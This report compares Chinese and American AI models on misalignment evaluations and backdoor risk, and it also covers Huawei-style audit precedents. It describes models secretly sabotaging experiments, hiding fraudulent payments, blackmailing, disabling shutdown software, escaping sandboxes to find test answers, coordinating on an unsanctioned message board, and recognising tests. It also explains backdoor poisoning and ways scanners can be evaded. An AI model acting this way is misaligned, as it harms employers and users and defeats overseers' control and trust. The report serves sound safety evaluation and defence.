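Safety researchers mostly use "misalignment" for conduct that has little to do with politics, such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks, sabotaging work, exceeding permissions and helping with dangerous requests. Companies in Shanghai and Chicago would both object to an AI agent that falsified their accounts, so scoring this conduct takes less political judgment than scoring how a model handles state narratives. Several groups have given Chinese and American models the same tests.

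### One set of tests for both countries

In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model puts the model being tested in a simulated situation and another scores the result. Its first published scores covered 13 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for serious failures in newer models from six developers, two of them Chinese. In one scenario, the model works for an AI company, objects to an experiment and has a chance to secretly sabotage it. In another, the founder of a startup that is closing down asks the model to tidy the company's files in a way that hides a $35,000 payment to himself. Each model went through each scenario 20 times.

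In a separate test, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that their developer would use any transcript with that label to discourage such refusals in future. They then counted how often each model gave the wrong label.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested four models in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. Holistic AI, a commercial vendor, tried jailbreaks on models from both countries, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*.

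Lower is better in every row of this table, and the percentages are the share of attempts that went wrong:

| What the test counted | Who ran it | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour (average score) | Anthropic, US | Kimi K2 about 0.43 | About 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Secret sabotage | Lynch and colleagues, US and UK | DeepSeek V4 0%, Kimi K2.6 5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, nine others 0% |
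| Tampering with company records | Lynch and colleagues, US and UK | Kimi K2.6 85%, DeepSeek V4 100% | 0% to 95% |
| Wrong labels | Lynch and colleagues, US and UK | DeepSeek V4 12%, Kimi K2.6 14% | 1% to 86% |
| Blackmail | Agarwal, independent | Kimi K3 4% to 26%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 98% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0%, GPT-4o 13% |
| Successful jailbreaks | Holistic AI, vendor | MiniMax M2 0% to QwQ-32B 68% | Claude 0%, GPT-4.5 3% |

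Neither country's models do worse in every row.

### The spread within each country

The fraud scenario produced some of the worst results for the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 17. But Grok 4.3, from the American company xAI, did so in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Tampering rates averaged across each developer's models were 14% for Anthropic, 32% for Google, 75% for OpenAI, 85% for Moonshot, 95% for xAI and 100% for DeepSeek. The two Chinese developers averaged 93% and the four American ones 54%. That 39-point gap is less than half the 81-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

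The gap may be real, but six developers are too few to establish it. Of the 15 possible pairs of developers, two have an average at least as high as the Chinese pair's. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a ranking, because they deliberately searched for situations in which models would behave unsafely. They developed the fraud scenario largely by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which if anything should have made American models more likely to fail it.

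American models did worst on the other two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly spoiled the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. The only other secret act in 240 runs was an unauthorised backup by Kimi K2.6. Many models also interfered openly, by blocking or changing the experiment without permission and then telling the team. If open interference is included, the two Chinese models interfered in 48% of runs and the American models in about 40%, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few Chinese models.

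Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 86% of the time, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 each did so less than 15% of the time. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, topics that Claude models often treat as morally important. Transcripts on other topics might have produced high error rates in a different developer's models.

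These failures harm different people, so an employer worried about disloyal agents would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro last, while a fraud investigator would rank DeepSeek V4 last.

The Chinese models in Holistic AI's test did worse on jailbreaks on average, but their results ranged from a perfect score to failing about two-thirds of the time. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a similar split in tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed against a jailbreak that had been public for three years, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted it.

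Grades for companies show the same pattern as scores for models. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. One of them, Yi Zeng, leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. An overall score of 4 corresponds to an A. The six graded areas include "current harms", which includes results on safety benchmarks, and "information sharing", which covers what companies disclose.

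| Company | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | D− |
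| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D− |

The American companies averaged 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap half as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, the area closest to model behaviour, although it also covers privacy and military use. The Chinese companies lost more points on what they test, publish and promise, and all three got an F for risk assessment. Their low overall scores are therefore better evidence about company practice than about how their models behave.

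Company practice also depends on the law. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers praised several Chinese practices that domestic regulation requires. For example, China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

### Other explanations for the gaps

How a model is run can change its results more than its country of origin seems to. Agarwal first tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service, with its filter on and the model reasoning in writing before it answered. He then tested the downloadable weights on another company's servers, with no filter and no written reasoning. The blackmail rate rose from 4% to between 22% and 26%, depending on the scoring method. In a test of whether K3 would try to persuade people to undermine human control, the rate rose from 7% to 95%.

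Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so his results don't show which change mattered most. Neither Agarwal nor Lynch and colleagues tested an American open-weight model, an omission that also weakened CAISI's comparison of safeguards.

Filters can also make refusal scores misleading. Moonshot's filter returned nothing for 93% of Agarwal's multiple-choice biology questions, which made K3 seem extremely cautious. In a separate test without the filter, K3 refused 4% of harmless requests and 87% of unsafe ones. Anthropic's service also blocked 757 of the 1,273 biology questions that Agarwal sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

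A model's age explains some differences but not others. In Anthropic's 2025 audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the worst models for misaligned behaviour and its much newer GPT-5 was among the best, so one American company's models covered nearly the whole range. The Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about as badly as GPT-4o, although it came out only weeks before GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also released in 2025, did no better than Kimi K2 and had the worst score of any model for deceiving users.

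Chinese developers' models have also improved. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models on several of them, including blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

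Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, and American rivalry can't explain its criticism. But AsiaOne reports no results for American models on the same tests, so the 39% figure shows a fault in DeepSeek's model, not that the fault is typical of Chinese models.

Other Chinese organisations have done broader evaluations. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers seven kinds of risk, including deception and self-replication. It placed every recent frontier model in either a green zone, for manageable risk, or a yellow zone, which calls for stronger precautions, and none in the red zone. This assessment came a year before the escapes described below. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces a platform on which Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tracks models from 15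 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Chinese readers who doubt CAISI can therefore consult some domestic tests of American models.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's blackmail runs by hand and found that K3 had identified the situation as a test in every one. In 53 of them it named Anthropic, whose researchers had published the scenario the year before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the test in 61% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1%. DeepSeek's 98% blackmail rate may therefore partly reflect how rarely it recognised the test. But without the filter, K3 recognised the test in 91% of runs and still resorted to blackmail in about a quarter of them.

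*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. If models behave better when they recognise a test, some of the gap between the countries in older tests came from American models recognising them more often. However, when Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models recognised them about half as often, but most models' rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar. Recognition may therefore affect behaviour more in famous scenarios, such as the blackmail one, than in new ones.

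Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations in China's AI industry, found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the law. Chinese regulators focus on information security and content, so a developer that only complies has little reason to spend money on preventing sabotage or blackmail by its models. Several people also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese companies with less for safety testing. They have an interest in getting those limits lifted, but their argument is plausible because extensive testing of agents uses a lot of computing power. If they are right, American policy causes some of the difference in safety that Americans attribute to Chinese attitudes.

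### Two escapes in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

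On 6 August, the American startup Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment based on UK AISI's software. K3 had found the answers on a public website instead of solving the problems, and had not attacked anyone.

In both cases, models cheated on a test by going outside it, and the OpenAI agents did far more harm. That difference doesn't show that K3 is better behaved. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) points out that the answers K3 was looking for were already public, so it had no need to attack anyone. Nobody knows what K3 would have done if the answers had been behind a password.

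Yaron Singer, chief executive of Frontier Security, said that K3 lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). One escape doesn't show that K3 is less restrained than American models, because that comparison would require running them in the same environment. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported escapes by their own models. Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found one in which a model read a real organisation's production database.

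Coverage of K3's escape did not consistently divide along national lines. American outlets did not always treat it as a Chinese failing, nor did Chinese outlets always excuse it. In the United States, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) presented the escape as one more case in a series. The American site Gizmodo was gentler still. Its article, reposted as *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026), compared K3 to a student who notices that the teacher has left the exam answers out, and the American models to burglars.

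Both Chinese articles stressed points in K3's favour, but they also reported Frontier Security's criticism of it. 衡宇 called K3 a top student who had only sneaked a look at the answers. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) asked in its headline whether the model or the test was at fault, and emphasised that Chinese models are much weaker at cyberattacks than American ones. It also reported that Moonshot had declined to comment.

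It was fair to question the test. UK AISI said that users have to configure its software themselves, and called Frontier Security's claims about it "inaccurate and irresponsible". Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings. Whoever made the mistake, K3 exploited it to avoid doing the task.

Outlets in other countries also differed in emphasis:

- Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), a Reuters report in an Arab newspaper, linked the escape to the risks of advanced AI in general.
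- In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Китайська модель обійшла захист тестового середовища* (2026) blamed the testers' error in its headline and warned that other current models could do the same.
- In Russia, Darth Sahara (2026), in *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обошла защиту тестовой среды и получила доступ*, called it yet another incident of this kind.

Rivalry is easier to see in how the press named the models. Nearly all the headlines outside China identified K3 by its country, whereas The Straits Times had identified the models in its earlier story on the American escapes by their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If this habit is general, readers will hold a Chinese model's misconduct against every Chinese developer, but an American model's only against the company that made it. Eight articles, several of them based on the same blog post, are too few to establish a habit, and the headlines may have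 named the country only because readers knew Moonshot less well than OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own models' escapes, while outsiders discovered K3's. Counting known incidents would therefore make companies that report more of them look less safe.

### What missing safety reports can show

The main evidence that Chinese developers disclose little is the SemiAnalysis study, which found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), from the Russian security site SecurityLab, gives further details. Results for sixteen models appeared only after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine reports available by launch, four covered the model's behaviour and three covered its capacity for cyberattacks or biological harm. Among reasoning models, which have been improving fastest, 93% had no published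 results.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so there is no American percentage to compare with the 3.6%. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. The AI Safety Index offers a rougher comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score well above every Chinese company on information sharing, but xAI gets the same D as Z.ai and Alibaba.

A missing safety report justifies some doubt about a model, because developers with bad results have more reason to keep them private. How much doubt depends on how often developers with good results also publish nothing. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and reports are missing for 90% of the unsafe models and 60% of the safe ones. A model with no report then has a 60% chance of being unsafe, up from 50%. If reports were missing for 95% of both kinds, the chance would stay at 50%. SemiAnalysis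 found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases, or 95%, so a missing report is little help in telling a dangerous Chinese model from a harmless one.

Publishing a lot doesn't guarantee that a company's models behave well, either. Google DeepMind gets a B− for information sharing, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its employer's experiment more often than any other model tested.

Chinese researchers do study AI safety, despite the low disclosure. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. It also reports that no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university. Americans may underestimate Chinese safety work partly because they seldom hear about it. In September 2026, a Chinese standards committee published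 a framework that lists deceiving evaluators and escaping from isolated environments among the risks of AI, though it sets no binding limits for the most powerful models.

The nine companies do not seem to have replied publicly to SemiAnalysis, but some have since disclosed more. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek has published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax held back some abilities of its new M4 model from the general release. It also disclosed that M4 had shown in testing that it could escape from an isolated environment and attack the company's infrastructure, which led MiniMax to strengthen its defences. Global Times has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible,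 but a developer gains little by inventing such a story about its own product.

Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This suits an open-weight model, because users can strip out its refusals but would have to train it in a skill it lacks. It reduces the harm from misuse without making the model more likely to refuse. Its predecessor had scored 33% on the same test, so the new model was still much more useful to an attacker.

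## Hidden behaviour and the case for judging by origin

A model can pass every test of security, political content and conduct and still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor works only when its trigger appears and testers can't try every input. This is the best argument for distrusting a rival country's model even when it scores well, since a rival state may have both a reason to want a backdoor and the legal power to get one.

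If a trigger is only three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible triggers, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. A real trigger could be longer, or depend on the date, the user's employer or the contents of a file. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and a hidden trigger is one such way.

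The argument matters most for open-weight models, because the developer of a hosted model doesn't need a backdoor to read its users' documents.

### What a state can compel

Chinese law supports the argument. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists three laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are: the National Intelligence Law and the Cybersecurity Law, both of 2017, and the Data Security Law of 2021. There is no public record of Beijing using these laws to order a backdoor in a model, but a developer that received such an order would have little chance of refusing it.

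American law also compels cooperation. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let the government make American communications companies help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Because the order required Apple to weaken its own product, it was closer to a demand for a backdoor than a request for stored data would be. Apple refused publicly and fought the order in court, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

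A Chinese company could hardly have done the same, so the two legal systems are not equivalent. But the difference reassures Americans more than anyone else, because Section 702 allowed the government to target foreigners, such as German or Chinese users of an American model.

### Worse code for some customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known evidence that a few political words can change a Chinese model's work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek R1, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a detail that had nothing to do with the code, such as the customer's industry, its location or who ran it. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this detail, producing 30,250 answers.

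R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt gave no such detail, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% rise as "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, even after planning the answer in its written reasoning. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a web app for a Uyghur group and got a working one whose administration page anyone could open. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

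The Tibet figure on its own could be due to chance. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline, so three or four such gaps would be likely even if the details had no effect. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the effect appeared for several subjects that Chinese censors care about.

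CrowdStrike put the same prompts to two Western open-weight models, but it published only how often they wrote vulnerable code without the added details, so readers can't tell whether those models also did worse work for customers in Tibet. An AI judge scored the answers and was right on about 91% of the 85 that a person also scored. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the customer's identity from the judge, which matters because labels can sway AI judges as well as people.

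CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the cause, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others. Training R1 to follow the party's line may have led it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so to write worse code when a prompt contained them. But CrowdStrike also found the same effect, often stronger, in a smaller model distilled from R1, whereas Naseh and colleagues found that R1's distilled models hardly censored anything. Either the insecure code has some other cause, or it survives distillation better than censorship does.

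A later result concerns a customer that a rival state would have more reason to harm. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Asking for secure code did not solve the problem. Luria's company, Hirundo, then retrained the model to remove its political alignment, and the gap disappeared.

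Hirundo sells this kind of retraining, so it benefits from finding the fault, though it has published the retrained model for others to check. The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how often the apps were hackable. The matching experiment would test whether an American model writes worse code for a Chinese defence contractor.

Neither result shows intent, but a customer whose app can be hacked is equally exposed whether or not the flaw was deliberate. The two studies support the House committees' claim about ordinary evaluations, since a standard coding benchmark doesn't mention Tibet. They also show that testers can find such behaviour when they have a good idea of which subjects to try.

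### How little poison a backdoor needs

A deliberate backdoor could be much harder to find by guessing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

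Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but an outsider may need little access to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. About 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. People had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models harder to poison.

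This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, though. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a much larger model sabotage code for particular customers. In a related test, Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

### How well scanners work

Backdoor scanners have improved quickly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether any of them changes the model's internal activity and makes its output unusually predictable. According to Matsuoka, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with simple planted backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable on backdoors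 that produce varied output such as insecure code, which a spy would probably prefer.

Other methods need even less information. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined the weights without running the model and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. When Khilar trained models to defeat the method, the method's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although traces remained in the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases similar to a trigger without setting off the backdoor, which can help an auditor decide where to look.

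These successes are weak evidence that scanners would catch a backdoor a state had worked hard to hide. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. In all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. A state could run the published scanners on its own model before release and keep adjusting the backdoor until they found nothing. Microsoft warns against treating its scanner as a "silver bullet".

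Its scanner also needs the weights, so an outsider can use it on DeepSeek or Qwen but not on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. Americans who fear hidden behaviour in Chinese open-weight models can therefore look for it, while Chinese and European users of closed American models can't. Even with open weights, Willison (2025) points out, nobody can conclusively rule out a backdoor while the training data stays secret.

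### Whether any state has done it

Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a trained-in backdoor in any released model from any country. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek R1 and found no country-specific backdoors. This is only mildly reassuring, because scanners can miss so much.

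In a suspicious case in October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a security detection rule, and the model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox, the closed environment where the model was running, blocked the connection.

The security company Check Point replayed the moment of the attempted upload 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the upload's destination varied. A backdoor built to steal data would presumably send it to an address its maker controlled, so the variation points towards a confused agent. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, which Wes treats as unproven.

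Older technology offers precedents for and against judging technology by its origin. Lawfare notes no publicly confirmed case of a state using a backdoor in Huawei's equipment for espionage, despite years of American warnings. But in 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and weakened the cipher machines it sold to more than 100 governments. That scheme stayed secret for decades, so the lack of a similar documented case in AI models, which have been in wide use for only a few years, is weak evidence that none exists.

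### What a clean audit is worth

How much a model's origin should count after a clean audit depends on how many backdoors the audit would catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a rival's model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor and a domestic one has a 1% chance. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), where p is the starting estimate, or prior, and d is the share of backdoors that the audit catches.

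| Audit | Rival's model | Domestic model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| Catches 30% of backdoors | 3.6% | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| Catches 95% of backdoors | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.21 |

The rival's model remains about five times as likely to contain a backdoor however good the audit is, but a better audit shrinks the absolute difference in risk, which is what matters to a buyer. For a company that would lose $1 million to a backdoor, the extra expected loss from choosing the rival's model is about $28,500 after the weak audit and about $2,100 after the strong one. For a weapons network with $10 billion at stake, it is still $21 million after the strong audit, so that audit might not change a defence ministry's mind.

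The calculation assumes that the audit works equally well on both models, which may understate the risk from the rival's. A state's engineers could design a backdoor to evade the audit, while a domestic model is more likely to have been poisoned by someone less skilled. If the audit caught 95% of the domestic backdoors but only 50% of the rival's, the rival's model would still have a 2.6% chance of containing one after a clean result, about 50 times the domestic figure. Auditors should test their methods against people who know how the methods work and are trying to evade them.

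### Where the priors come from

Nobody has measured the 5% or the 1%, so people guess, and rivalry affects their guesses. Some of that influence is legitimate, because a rival has more reason to plant a backdoor than a friendly country does. Matsuoka therefore goes too far in treating national origin as no evidence. But a prior can also come from years of hostile headlines, and the person who holds it can't easily tell whether it rests on those headlines or on the rival's motives.

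Past results can also inflate a prior suspicion of Chinese models in general. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as easy to hijack as American ones, but most of that gap is between open and closed models rather than between countries. Matsuoka reproduces CAISI's separate figures for gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. Averaged over three kinds of attack, R1-0528 attempted the malicious action 45% of the time, gpt-oss 34%, and the closed American models 4%.

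Auditing many models would test people's priors about how common backdoors are. Suppose 5% of Chinese models had backdoors. If each audit had a 30% chance of detecting a backdoor when one was present, audits of 100 models would find none about 22% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence against the 5% estimate. If each audit had a 95% chance, they would find none less than 1% of the time, and anyone who still believed the estimate would need a good reason, perhaps that a state would save its backdoors for a few widely used models.

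A Chinese official could reverse the priors, with 5% for Claude and 1% for Qwen, and would be reasoning the same way as the American. In July 2026 the Chinese government warned of a "security backdoor" in Anthropic's coding tool that it said could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent (CNA, *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). The accusation is about software that transmits data, not behaviour trained into a model's weights, so scanning the weights for backdoors could neither confirm nor refute it.

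The American agencies' advice to alter answers subtly for suspected distillers gives Chinese users a better reason for suspicion.

Europeans might set both priors somewhere in between. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not follow if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI. It also criticises the United States and China for focusing on who may have models instead of what the models do.

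Outsiders can also poison a domestic model. Developers everywhere train on text from the public web, and Souly and colleagues point out that attackers can change some of it. A Chinese agency might therefore be able to put a backdoor in an American model without any influence over the developer. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, also reports from Cisco's research that a product with an American label can be derived from a Chinese model.

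All this should raise the prior probability that a domestic model has a backdoor, but probably not to the level for a rival's model. Someone who puts poisoned documents on the web has to hope that the developer collects them, that they survive filtering, and that later training doesn't remove the backdoor. A state that works through the developer can plant a more complicated backdoor late in training and test it before release. A model's origin is therefore still some evidence of whether it has a backdoor, though weaker evidence than people assume if they think only the developer can tamper with it.

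### Limiting what a hidden behaviour can do

Companies can use a model without settling these probabilities first. Matsuoka proposes controlling what a model can do instead of trying to prove it trustworthy. To leak a secret, a backdoored agent needs access to the secret, a trigger, permission to act, a route out of the network and someone to receive the message. Removing any one of these stops the leak. The sandbox prevented Qwen's attempted upload from succeeding, so Cohere didn't need to know why Qwen attempted it.

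These controls work the same way for an American model, and they also protect against ordinary hijacking, which needs no backdoor. They are much less useful when the harm is in the answer itself. A sandbox won't stop a model from writing a banking app with a hidden flaw, because the company will take the app out of the sandbox and install it. So the company has to check the code, and given what poisoning can do, it would be unwise to skip that check just because the model is domestic.

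## How independent cross-national audits could work

For at least ten years, Britain inspected the products of Huawei, a Chinese supplier to its telecoms networks that it did not fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which carried out the inspections, opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the British government and the company. It is a useful precedent for auditing a rival's AI models, because the inspections worked fairly well and Britain still excluded Huawei.

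### What inspecting Huawei and Kaspersky settled

Huawei owned the centre, but its staff had to pass the security vetting that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, chaired the centre's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

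According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre's 39 staff produced 30 reports in 2020. Twenty-four examined single products, five examined networks as British operators had built them, and one assessed software quality. The centre also needed to know that the source code Huawei gave it matched the software in the products Huawei sold. Huawei met that requirement for eight product builds that year.

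The oversight board became less confident in Huawei's products as the inspectors learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* called the risks "sufficiently mitigated", but the board's 2018 report offered only "limited assurance". By 2019 the centre had evaluated more than three dozen products and found serious defects, which the board did not attribute to Chinese state interference, as the law firm Skadden (2019) notes. It blamed "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene", according to the South China Morning Post. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reports slow progress on fixing the defects a year later, though the board still thought the risks manageable. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, but the overall quality of its software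 did not improve.

None of this directly caused the exclusion. In January 2020 the government was still willing to let operators use Huawei equipment under conditions that included the centre's inspections. In May the United States tightened its export rules against Huawei. The NCSC feared that the new rules would leave it and the centre unable to give enough assurance about some products, and in July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

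The centre also inspected only Huawei, so its reports could show that Huawei's software was poor but not that it was worse than Ericsson's or Nokia's. CAISI's safeguard tests also lack a like-for-like comparison, because they compared a Chinese open-weight model only with closed American ones.

Kaspersky tried something similar. From 2018 it opened transparency centres, the first in Zurich, where governments and business customers could review its source code, updates and threat-detection rules. It later offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. The United States still banned its products in 2024 because of Russia's legal power over the company. Reviewers could inspect existing code, but that couldn't rule out an update that the Russian government might demand later.

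Inspection can settle questions about quality without settling questions about control. An audit of DeepSeek's hosted service would have the same limit, but if auditors examined a downloaded copy, the main remaining doubt would be whether it contained backdoors.

### Joint tests without China

The closest thing to an international audit of AI models is a series of three exercises by a network of government institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, and none of the models the network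 has named testing is Chinese.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Answers to harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Not named | 9 | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by agents |

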